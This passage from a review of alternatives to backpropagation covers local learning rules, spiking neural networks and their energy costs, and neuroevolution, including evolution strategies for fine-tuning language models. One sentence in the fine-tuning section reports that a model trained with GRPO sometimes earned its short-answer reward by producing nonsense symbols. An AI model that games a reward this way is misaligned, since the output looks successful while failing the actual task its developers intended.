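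Forward-Forward has a different problem. Each layer learns from the output of the layer below while that layer is still changing, as Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *The Price of Locality*. They proved an upper bound on the loss that remains as a result. They acknowledge that an upper bound does not prove that any loss must remain, but their training curves did flatten out early.

They also showed that the activity for different images becomes more alike in deeper layers, until extra layers add almost nothing. Backpropagation avoids this because its error signal stays different for different images in every layer. Their convergence proofs apply only while the weights stay near their starting values, but the weights of large networks usually move further during learning.

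For Hebbian rules, the difficulty of the task probably matters most. Common patterns such as edges and patches of colour help a lot in telling a frog from a truck. But ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the details that separate them are rare, so a rule that learns common patterns will tend to miss them. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) tested networks on video and sound and found that adding depth generally made the biologically constrained rules less accurate.

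### Hinton's change of mind

In September 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and thought the field should throw it away and start again. He did not believe the brain worked that way, and he thought that learning without labels would probably require something else. He kept using backpropagation, including for the capsule networks he published that October. In 2018 he, Bartunov and others documented how badly the alternatives did on ImageNet. In his 2022 paper on Forward-Forward, his own alternative, he wrote that it was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was not an issue.

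By May 2023, when Hinton left Google, he had almost reversed his view. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's. He also stressed that identical digital copies of a model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do. He cut his estimate of the time until AI surpasses people from 30–50 years to 5–20.

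The argument is about knowledge per connection, and LLMs clearly store more of it than brains do. People are still better at learning from little experience. A brain has far more connections than experiences to fill them, while an LLM has few connections for the amount of data it learns from, so the two may need different learning algorithms. A better learning rule than backpropagation could therefore exist, but this is weak support for the claim that general AI has to wait for one. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known doubter of backpropagation, no longer makes that claim.

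### Hebbian memory in a language model

At least one recent language model uses Hebb's rule. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Pathway, describes a network with two kinds of connection strength. The fast kind follows Hebb's rule while the model reads. When two neurons are active together, the link between them strengthens, and the pattern of strengthened links is the model's working memory for that text.

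The slow kind stores the model's knowledge of language, including which neurons respond to which words. It is trained by ordinary backpropagation through time, which also carries errors back through earlier tokens.

The Hebbian part therefore stores a passage, and backpropagation does what people normally call learning. Attention already gives transformers a working memory, and one simplified form of attention is mathematically the same as summing Hebbian products. The design may prove useful, but it is not evidence that Hebbian rules can train a language model.

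### Energy, chips and the brain

The practical case for local rules is about hardware. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists less traffic between layers, parallel updates, and possible energy savings where communication is the bottleneck, if suitable hardware exists. Forward-Forward's working memory also does not grow with network depth, because it stores nothing for a backward pass.

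Equilibrium propagation suits analogue circuits because they settle physically, without simulation. Researchers have run it or close variants on networks of resistors and on an Ising machine, a device that finds low-energy states. *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025) proposes using coupled oscillators. According to Kerjan and colleagues, the physical demonstrations are all very small. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) brings the approach closer to language-model designs, using a transformer that learns to pick up a task from examples in its input. A simpler network of resistors failed at the same task.

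If such hardware matured, a device could learn on its own chip without a data centre. But analogue chips differ slightly from one another, so weights learned on one chip may not work on another. Analogue models would therefore lack the easy copying that Hinton considered the great advantage of digital models.

The argument from neuroscience is that the brain must assign credit somehow. Bartunov and colleagues argued that people learn complex tasks that evolution never prepared them for, so the brain's algorithm must be powerful, and a theory of it should eventually work on hard problems too. Critics could reply that a bare network also lacks the brain's other features. Comparing networks with brain recordings has not settled which rule the brain uses. Lin and colleagues found that their method produced activity somewhat closer to recordings from the prefrontal cortex than backpropagation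 did. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that untrained convolutional networks could match the early visual cortex better than trained ones. If a network can resemble the brain before it has learned anything, the resemblance is weak evidence of how the brain learns.

Local learning rules have reached stage 2, since researchers have tested all the main families on ImageNet. The strictly local rules perform much worse than backpropagation there, and the rules that perform comparably do so by approximating it. No widely used system relies on any of them for training.

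## Spiking neural networks

Spiking neural networks change the signals that neurons exchange, whereas Hebb's rule and its successors change how a network learns. An ordinary artificial neuron passes on a number such as 0.37. A real neuron mostly sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which are all about the same size, so it conveys information through how often and when it fires. Advocates of spiking networks claim that spikes save energy and, separately, that general intelligence needs them.

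### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking networks use a simple model of a neuron that adds up its input, slowly forgets it, and fires when the total is large enough. The running total is the membrane potential v. At each time step it follows this rule:

vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − Vsₜ + xₜ₊₁, where sₜ = 1 if vₜ ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the weighted input, λ is the fraction of the potential that survives the leak, V is the firing threshold and s is the spike. With λ = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.5, the first six steps are:

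| Step | Left over from the step before | Potential after input | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 | 0.48 | No |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | No |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Yes |

The neuron fires every third step. A stronger input makes it fire more often, and an input of 0.15 never makes it fire, because the leak keeps the potential below 0.75. Rate coding uses firing frequency to represent a number.

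The neuron is also sensitive to timing. Two pulses of 0.6 that arrive together bring the potential to 1.2, and the neuron fires. If the second pulse comes two steps after the first, the potential reaches only 0.98 and the neuron does not fire.

In 1997, Wolfgang Maass showed that a single spiking neuron sensitive to precise spike times can compute a function for which an ordinary network needs hundreds of hidden neurons. He called spiking networks the third generation of neural networks. Most large spiking networks use some form of rate coding, so they lose this advantage in neuron count.

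The energy argument for spiking networks starts from the brain, which runs roughly 100 billion neurons on about 20 watts. A spiking neuron computes almost nothing when it receives no input. When a spike arrives, its value is 1, so the neuron can add the weight to its total without multiplying. Mike Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computing lab, makes the case in *Intel Aims for Efficient Brain-Scale Neuromorphic AI Research*, saying that "the computing cost of today's AI models is rising at unsustainable rates."

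### Training through a spike

Backpropagation depends on how much a neuron's output changes when its potential changes slightly. For a spiking neuron, this slope is almost always zero. If the potential is 0.9 and the threshold is 1, raising the potential to 0.91 still produces no spike. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this slope, so no error reaches the earlier layers. Researchers have three ways around this.

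With surrogate gradients, the network fires real spikes on the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth curve on the backward pass. One such slope is 1 − |v − V|, where v is the neuron's potential and V is its threshold. With a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.9 gives a slope of 0.9, and the slope falls to zero further from the threshold. The computer treats the time steps as extra layers and stores what happened in each one. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) points out that memory use therefore grows with the number of steps, and that real neurons probably can't learn this way.

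In conversion, researchers train an ordinary network and then replace each neuron's output with a firing rate. Over five time steps, outputs of 0.6 and 0.63 both become three spikes, so more precision requires more steps.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a relative of Hebb's rule, strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the sender fires just after. It has the same credit assignment problem as other local rules. *Attention via Synaptic Plasticity is All You Need* (2025) uses it for the narrower task of computing attention in a small spiking transformer. The network scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10, about two points below another spiking transformer of the same size.

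### Results on images and text

Direct training has made steady progress on ImageNet. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) traces it from Spikformer, which scored 74.8% in 2023 with four time steps, to later designs above 80%. *SAFformer* (May 2026) reported 80.4% with 27 million parameters. That is less than two points below ConvNeXt-Tiny, an ordinary convolutional network with about 29 million parameters, which scored 82.1% in 2022. The best ordinary networks, which are far larger, score about 90%. Recent gains have been small. *Rethinking Attention Locality in Spiking Transformers* (2026) added between half a point and one point to three existing designs.

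Language has been harder for spiking networks. SpikeGPT, from 2023, was the first spiking model trained directly to generate text, according to *SpikeDecoder* (2026). It has up to 216 million parameters and learned through surrogate gradients. It replaces attention with RWKV, a recurrent method that carries a running summary of the text from token to token, but it still uses ordinary multiplication at several points. Other spiking language models make similar compromises. SpikeLM and SpikeLLM keep the standard attention formula, according to *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026).

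### How far SpikingBrain spikes

The largest models with "spiking" in their name come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the attention in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, with approximations that need less computation. It then trained the model on about 150 billion more tokens, roughly 2% of what training from scratch would take. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted a newer Qwen model using only 14 billion tokens. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

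| Model | Parameters | MMLU | Comparable Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | 65.8 | 74.2 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion, of which 12 billion are active for each token | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | 69.0 | 73.1 |

These scores are for versions that compute with ordinary numbers. With spikes switched on, the two 2025 models each scored about two points lower on MMLU.

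The spiking step in SpikingBrain-7B sets a threshold equal to the average absolute value of the activations entering a layer, divided by 3. It then divides each activation by the threshold and rounds to a whole number. For activations of 0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, the average is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, so the spike counts are 2, −1, 9 and 0. A specialized chip could send one pulse for each 1 in a count's binary form, so 9, which is 1001 in binary, would take two pulses. The average across the model is 1.13 pulses per activation.

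This is very close to quantisation, the standard practice of rounding a model's numbers to save memory and power. The neurons do not leak and keep no potential from one token to the next. On a graphics chip, the counts stay whole numbers and there are no spikes.

The main speed-up, a more than 100-fold cut in the time to start answering a 4-million-token prompt, comes from an attention mechanism that needs less computation. Pan and colleagues confirmed this by adding the components one at a time to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The new attention cut the wait on a 128,000-token prompt from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, while spike coding made no difference to speed. According to the 2026 paper, the design was simplified so much because neurons with real spiking dynamics are poorly suited to large-scale training.

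### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Spiking networks make more sense on chips built for them. Each core of Intel's Loihi 2, released in 2021, keeps its own memory beside its computing circuits. The chip's neurons send spikes directly to one another instead of communicating through memory, which Intel says lowers power use.

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point*. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 87 such machines and 226 kilowatts, about 11,000 times the power the brain uses. The comparison with the human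 brain is rough because chips can update their neurons faster than a brain can, but it shows that spikes alone do not explain the brain's low power use.

The published uses of Hala Point are modest. Intel recommends it for live video, speech and wireless signals, and says that Ericsson Research is using Loihi 2 to make telecoms networks more efficient. Sandia National Laboratories describes Hala Point as a research tool in *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. Intel had not commercialised its two previous large systems and did not plan to sell this one either, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024).

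Newer companies make bolder promises. The Dutch firm Innatera, which launched a spiking chip for sensors in 2025, claims up to 500 times lower energy use than conventional AI processors. Unconventional AI, which the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao founded the same year, says it wants to build a computer as efficient as biology. Neither statement is a measurement on a large model.

### Counting the energy of memory

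Most published energy savings are calculated rather than measured. Researchers count the operations in both networks, assume 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each multiply-and-add in the ordinary network and 0.9 for each addition in the spiking one, and compare the totals. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) calculated a 12.5-fold saving this way. It also estimated the energy needed to move data, which was slightly higher for the spiking network, and found that the spiking network's estimated total was still lower.

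The 4.6 picojoules are for 32-bit arithmetic, which few companies would use to run a finished model. With 8-bit numbers, a multiply-and-add uses about 0.23 picojoules by SpikingBrain's own figures, less than the 0.9 picojoules assigned to a spiking network's addition.

The larger omission is the energy used to access memory. An ordinary network fetches each weight once for each input, but a spiking network may have to fetch it again every time a spike arrives. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes these repeated fetches. It also makes the comparison fairer by matching each spiking network with a "twin" that has the same structure but sends one short whole number in place of the spikes. For a neuron that can fire once in each of five steps, that number needs only 3 bits, because there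 are six possible spike counts, from 0 to 5.

Using figures partly from Intel's first Loihi chip, Yan and colleagues estimate that routing a single spike between cores takes 3 picojoules, while sending one bit in a steady stream of data takes 0.25. The twin's 3-bit number therefore takes 0.75 picojoules, a quarter of the energy of a spike. To match it, a spiking neuron with five time steps could fire in only 5% of them on average. When they added the energy for arithmetic and weight fetching, the break-even rate was 5.7%. They take a 10% firing rate over four steps as typical of well-known spiking designs.

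They then measured firing rates in real networks and put those rates into the same model. The last column is the spiking network's energy divided by its twin's, so a number above 1 means that the spiking network uses more energy.

| Network and task | Time steps | Firing rate | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 7.1% | 1.26 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
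| Transformer, judging the sentiment of film reviews | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 15 | – | 3.79 |

Even the narrow win sacrificed accuracy. With three steps, the CIFAR-10 network was only 82% accurate. With seven, it reached 93% but used 2.2 times as much energy as its twin. Transformers do badly because their neurons fire so often that both networks work best when they send everything in a steady stream. The spiking version then sends 15 bits for every 4 its twin sends, almost exactly the ratio for Llama-2.

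Yan and colleagues also found conditions in which spikes win:

- The hardware routes spikes cheaply. When a spike cost no more than a streamed bit, the spiking version of VGG16 won all 12 comparisons and used 13% to 41% less energy. At the Loihi price it won one.
- Each active neuron fires only once, and the timing of that spike carries the value. This code won 7 of 12 comparisons.
- The network needs few time steps. With one step, the break-even firing rate rises to about 30%.

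Their 5.7% threshold comes from a model, and raising or lowering the energy needed to move data by up to half shifts it to between 3.4% and 10.8%. But other researchers reached the same conclusion. *STEP* (2025) found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy than a quantised one for arithmetic, but more in total when memory was included. *Sustainable AI* (2025) argues that a fair test needs an ordinary network with the optimisations engineers use in practice, such as reusing data and skipping zeros.

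In 2025 Pan and colleagues estimated that spikes in their SpikingBrain model would use 6.8 times less energy than 8-bit arithmetic, while acknowledging that this left out control circuits and the way memory fetches data in blocks. In 2026 the same group designed a circuit and simulated it with real inputs from their new model. The saving fell to 1.9 times, with the circuit using 317 milliwatts against 593 for an 8-bit design. That is still a useful gain, and the circuit was 71% smaller. But each pulse stands for one binary digit of a rounded number, so the gain may have more to do with processing numbers bit by bit than with anything the brain does.

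Spiking networks are most promising where the input seldom changes, as with a microphone in a quiet room or a camera watching an empty corridor. The 2023 review cites savings of up to a thousandfold, which it attributes largely to sparse activity and to ignoring unchanged data. A language model processing a document has no such periods of unchanging input.

### Whether intelligence needs spikes

The evidence that general intelligence needs spikes is much weaker than the evidence that they can save energy. Brains use spikes, but that may be because spikes can carry signals along thin fibres, where a graded voltage would fade within millimetres. Some neurons that signal over short distances, including many in the retina, do not use spikes.

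Maass's theorem doesn't show that spiking neurons are necessary either, because ordinary networks can compute the same functions with more neurons. The case is even weaker for rate coding. Yan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a quantised neuron can exactly reproduce the output of a rate-coded spiking neuron, so a network of rate-coded spiking neurons can't do anything that an ordinary network can't.

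Results so far agree with the theory. The strongest spiking language models got their abilities from Qwen and lost some of them in the conversion. A defender of spiking networks could argue that their real advantage is precise timing, which conversion discards. Nobody has shown this on a hard task at scale, but surrogate gradients now make it possible to try.

Spiking networks have reached stage 2. Directly trained networks exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet, and researchers have converted language models of up to 76 billion parameters into spiking networks. No widely used AI system runs on spikes.

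## Neuroevolution

Spiking neurons are hard to train with backpropagation because their output has almost no usable slope. Neuroevolution works without slopes. It makes many variants of a neural network, scores each on a task, and builds the next generation from the best variants. Evolution can change a network's weights, its wiring (which neurons connect to which), or both.

### Evolving weights and wiring

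David Montana and Lawrence Davis trained neural networks in 1989 with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and lets the better ones reproduce. Children are produced by mutation, which makes a small random change, or by crossover, which mixes two parents. Most early researchers chose the wiring by hand, usually with one hidden layer, and evolved only the weights.

Crossover often damaged the children. Suppose a network's three hidden neurons do jobs A, B and C. Their order doesn't affect the output, so [A, B, C] and [C, B, A] are the same network written in two ways. A child that takes its first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first is [C, B, C], which has lost A. A network with ten hidden neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings.

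Evolving the wiring makes this harder, because the parents may differ in size. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, solved the problem with a method called NEAT:

1. *Start small.* Every network begins with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden neurons.
2. *Grow.* A mutation can add a connection or put a new neuron in the middle of an existing one. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the connection out keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.
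3. *Mark the history.* Each new connection gets the next number in a running count, and all its descendants keep that number.
4. *Cross over by number.* Connections with the same number line up, and the child takes each from either parent at random. Unmatched connections come from the fitter parent.
5. *Form species.* Networks compete mainly with similar networks, so a new structure has time to improve before it faces the whole population.

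NEAT measures how different two networks are with the formula δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W. D is the number of unmatched connections within the range of the other network's connection numbers, E is the number beyond that range, and W is the average weight difference between matching connections. N is the number of connections in the larger network, though Stanley and Miikkulainen allow N = 1 when both have fewer than 20. Suppose one network has connections 1–5 and 7, the other has 1–6, and W is 0.5. With N = 1 and the coefficients used in most of the experiments (c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1, c₃ = 0.4), δ = 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. That is below the threshold of 3, so the two belong to the same species. NEAT also divides each network's score by the size of its species, which stops one species from taking over.

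On a simulated task of balancing two poles on a cart, NEAT was five times faster than the best method with fixed wiring. But it needed to test 4,755 networks on average to learn XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with a single hidden neuron can compute XOR. Growing a network the size of GPT-3 would take impractically long, because NEAT gives every connection its own gene and adds only one or two per structural mutation.

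Neuroevolution scaled better when it evolved only a network's wiring. In 2018, Google researchers evolved the design of an image classifier called AmoebaNet and trained each candidate's weights with backpropagation. AmoebaNet scored about 84% on ImageNet, among the best results at the time, but it relied on backpropagation, the training method that neuroevolution was supposed to replace.

### The evolution strategies update

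Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in the 1960s and 70s, keep the network's wiring fixed and need no crossover. The modern version makes copies of the network, randomly perturbs all the weights in each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the perturbations that scored well.

Write F(θ) for the score of a network with weights θ, and g for the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each weight. Each copy has weights θ + σε, where σ is the size of the noise and ε is a list of random draws from a standard bell curve, one per weight. For small σ:

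F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ(ε · g)

Now multiply both sides by the draw for one weight, εⱼ, and average over many copies. The term F(θ)εⱼ averages to zero because the draws are positive as often as negative. In the other term, the products of different draws also average to zero, while εⱼ² averages to 1. This leaves σgⱼ, which is the slope for that weight times σ. Dividing by σ gives the update, with n copies and a step size α:

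θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ

The formula does not require a smooth score. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains that it gives the exact slope of the average score of the noisy copies, and that this average is smooth even when the score itself jumps.

Suppose a network has one weight, θ = 1, and its score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. Let σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

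- The first copy draws ε = 1. Its weight is 1.5 and its score is −2.25.
- The second draws ε = −1. Its weight is 0.5 and its score is −6.25.
- The estimated slope is (−2.25 × 1 + −6.25 × −1) / (2 × 0.5) = 4, which is exactly right.
- The weight moves to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, and the score rises from −4 to −2.56.

The draws in this example were lucky. With draws of 1 and 0.5, the estimate would be −3.8 and the weight would move the wrong way. Subtracting the average score from each copy's score first would change the estimate to 0.2, which at least has the right sign. Salimans and colleagues reduced such errors by testing each perturbation together with its negative.

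### Noise and parallel computing

Each copy of the network returns a single score that reflects the changes to all its weights, so the effects of the other weights add noise to the estimate for any one of them. If small changes have roughly additive effects, the squared size of the noise is about d/n times that of the true gradient, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, this ratio is more than 200 million. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient in one backward pass.

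Salimans and colleagues acknowledged that theory predicts evolution strategies will scale poorly with the number of weights, but argued that scaling depends on the difficulty of the problem. If every input to a simple linear model appears twice, the number of weights doubles but the problem is no harder. Evolution strategies behave exactly as before if the noise and the step size are halved.

Evolution strategies have an advantage over standard reinforcement learning when rewards are delayed. Standard reinforcement learning explores by randomising each action, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions before the reward arrives. Evolution strategies randomise the weights once per attempt, so this noise doesn't grow with the length of the attempt.

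The other advantage of evolution strategies is that computers sharing the work need to communicate less. With backpropagation, they have to exchange whole gradients. With evolution strategies, every computer can know the others' random seeds in advance and recreate their perturbations, so each one needs to send only its score, a single number.

### The revival of 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine, about as long as reinforcement learning took. On 1,440 cores, it took 10 minutes. They also trained networks to play 51 Atari games, in about an hour each on 720 processors. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than A3C, a reinforcement learning method that had trained for a day.

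This speed required more training data. Evolution strategies used a billion frames per Atari game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but total computation was about the same because evolution strategies skip the backward pass. On the harder simulated robots, they needed up to eight times as much data as a leading reinforcement learning method.

In December 2017, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues showed in *Deep Neuroevolution* that even a simple genetic algorithm could evolve networks with over four million weights. Uber, where they worked, said the algorithm beat two leading methods, A3C and DQN, on many Atari games. Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley announced this paper and four related ones in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution* (2017).

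That era was short. Clune, Stanley and Such said in *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution* (2018) that the work took a lot of computation, although they had already reduced it enough to train an Atari player in hours on one personal computer. The methods also struggled when rewards were sparse or misleading, and Conti, Madhavan and colleagues noted in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knew how to make evolution strategies explore in a directed way. Meanwhile, research moved towards language models. Backpropagation can compute exact gradients for text prediction, so there was little reason to estimate them from noisy scores.

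### Fine-tuning language models

Interest in neuroevolution returned when laboratories began training language models on whether their final answers were correct. That reward can't be differentiated, so reinforcement learning, like evolution strategies, has to estimate a gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), including NEAT co-inventor Miikkulainen, applied evolution strategies to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 randomly altered copies of the model per update.

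Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by calculating 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares percentage accuracy with the best result from two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

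| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

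Every method used the same number of attempts at the questions. Qiu and colleagues do not know why 30 copies are enough, but they suggest that only a few directions in a trained model's weights matter for a new task. They fine-tuned pretrained models and did not show that evolution could do the pretraining.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes earned the reward with nonsense symbols, but evolution strategies never did. They suggest that a trick that works for one exact set of weights seldom works for noisy copies of those weights.

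### A replication that found the opposite

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the method with Qiu and colleagues' code on two small models and four tasks. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, the two groups' accuracy figures were very different:

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu | Evolution strategies, Abdi | Best GRPO, Qiu | GRPO, Abdi |
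|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 37.6 |

Most of the reversal comes from GRPO, which performed far better in the second group's experiments. Qiu and colleagues had tried several settings for each reinforcement learning run, but they also found those methods very sensitive to settings, so part of the advantage they reported for evolution strategies may have come from weak baselines. The methods were close on the other three tasks, with GRPO ahead by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points in five comparisons and evolution strategies ahead by 1.4 in one.

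Abdi and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while it trained on Countdown. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO, but with evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times further from their starting point than GRPO had.

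This suggests a limit to Salimans and colleagues' argument about difficulty. Noise in directions that do not affect the new task can still damage older skills that depend on the same weights. The evidence comes from only one model and one older skill. It also conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' experiment on short answers, in which evolution strategies changed the model's output less than GRPO did at a similar reward.

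### Low-rank noise and larger populations

Thirty copies is a small population, but larger ones are difficult because each copy normally needs its own set of billions of perturbed weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that reduces this requirement. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary noise takes almost 17 million random numbers per copy. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, so 8,192 numbers describe each copy's noise. All the copies can also share the most demanding part of the computation. With large populations, EGGROLL was more than a hundred times faster than the ordinary method. The combined update can still change the matrix in any direction because it adds up the noise from many copies.

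Sarkar and colleagues mostly used RWKV-7, a recurrent language model that leaves more memory free for copies of the model than a transformer does. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A 7-billion-parameter version beat GRPO on school mathematics problems. With 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 13% to 30%, but there was no GRPO baseline because GRPO needed too much memory. On Qwen transformers, their method and GRPO performed about equally.

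Evolution strategies have also been used to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. The model predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained with backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 (lower is better). But it needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two networks had different designs. The difference in compute is the clearest sign that evolution strategies are a poor way to do the main part of language-model training.

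Later work improved the method for fine-tuning. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that the simplified noise adds only 0.098% to the variance in a matrix 4,096 wide. They also replaced the two mirrored tests per perturbation with one. In the same running time, this beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds, which matters when a program can check the answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to optimize a reward that depends on two separate outputs, a model's answer and its report of whether it knows the answer.

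### Merging models

Evolution works more easily when it has few numbers to search. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes how the Tokyo company Sakana AI used it to evolve recipes for combining existing language models. One kind of recipe sets how much each model contributes to the blended weights in each layer. For example, an equal blend of the weights 0.2 and 0.6 gives 0.4. Another kind chooses which layers to stack and in what order.

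Sakana AI merged one model that was good at Japanese with two that were good at mathematics, each with 7 billion parameters, in different ways. It scored the merged models on school problems in Japanese, kept the best, and repeated the process more than 100 times. The final model got 55.2% on a separate test of Japanese mathematics problems, while its parents got 30.0%, 18.4% and 9.6%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Model Merging Evolves*. A 7-billion-parameter version made only by blending weights averaged 70.5% on nine general Japanese tests, compared with 66.1% for its best parent and 71.5% for the best of three models ten times its size. The final model, made by both blending weights and stacking layers, averaged 66.2% on those tests.

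Sakana AI says its evolutionary model merging method is now part of mergekit and Optuna Hub, two widely used open-source tools. The method is practical and needs little compute, but all of the merged model's knowledge comes from parent models trained with backpropagation.

### Programs as the population

In systems such as AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the population consists of computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic test. A language model reads some of the better programs and proposes changes, the test scores the results, and the best programs go back into the pool. The pool preserves different kinds of solution, much as species do in NEAT. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. Google also used it to improve how its data centres schedule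 work.

This counts as absorption because evolution contributes the loop of variation and selection, while a language model replaces random mutation. Gradient-based training produced the model's weights, which do not change during the search. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that evolutionary search is useful, but it does not test whether evolution can train a large network. *TurboEvolve* (2026) develops the approach further, aiming to make such searches faster and more reliable.

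### Open-ended evolution as a route to general AI

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it did so without aiming for it. Stanley and his colleague Joel Lehman argue that searching for a distant goal often fails because the necessary intermediate steps do not look like the goal, so they prefer to reward novelty. An open-ended system would keep inventing new problems and new solutions, as nature does. In 2019 Clune proposed using algorithms to generate AI by learning its network designs, learning rules and training environments. He thought this might be the fastest route to general AI.

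Some evidence supports the argument about novelty. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues found that selecting networks for new behaviour solved a problem that reward-maximising algorithms could not. But no open-ended system has yet produced anything close to general intelligence.

The main objection is the amount of computation. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history together performed around 10⁴¹ operations. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶, so repeating evolution would take more than 100 trillion times as much. The estimate is very rough, but even if it were a million times too high, repeating evolution would still be far out of reach.

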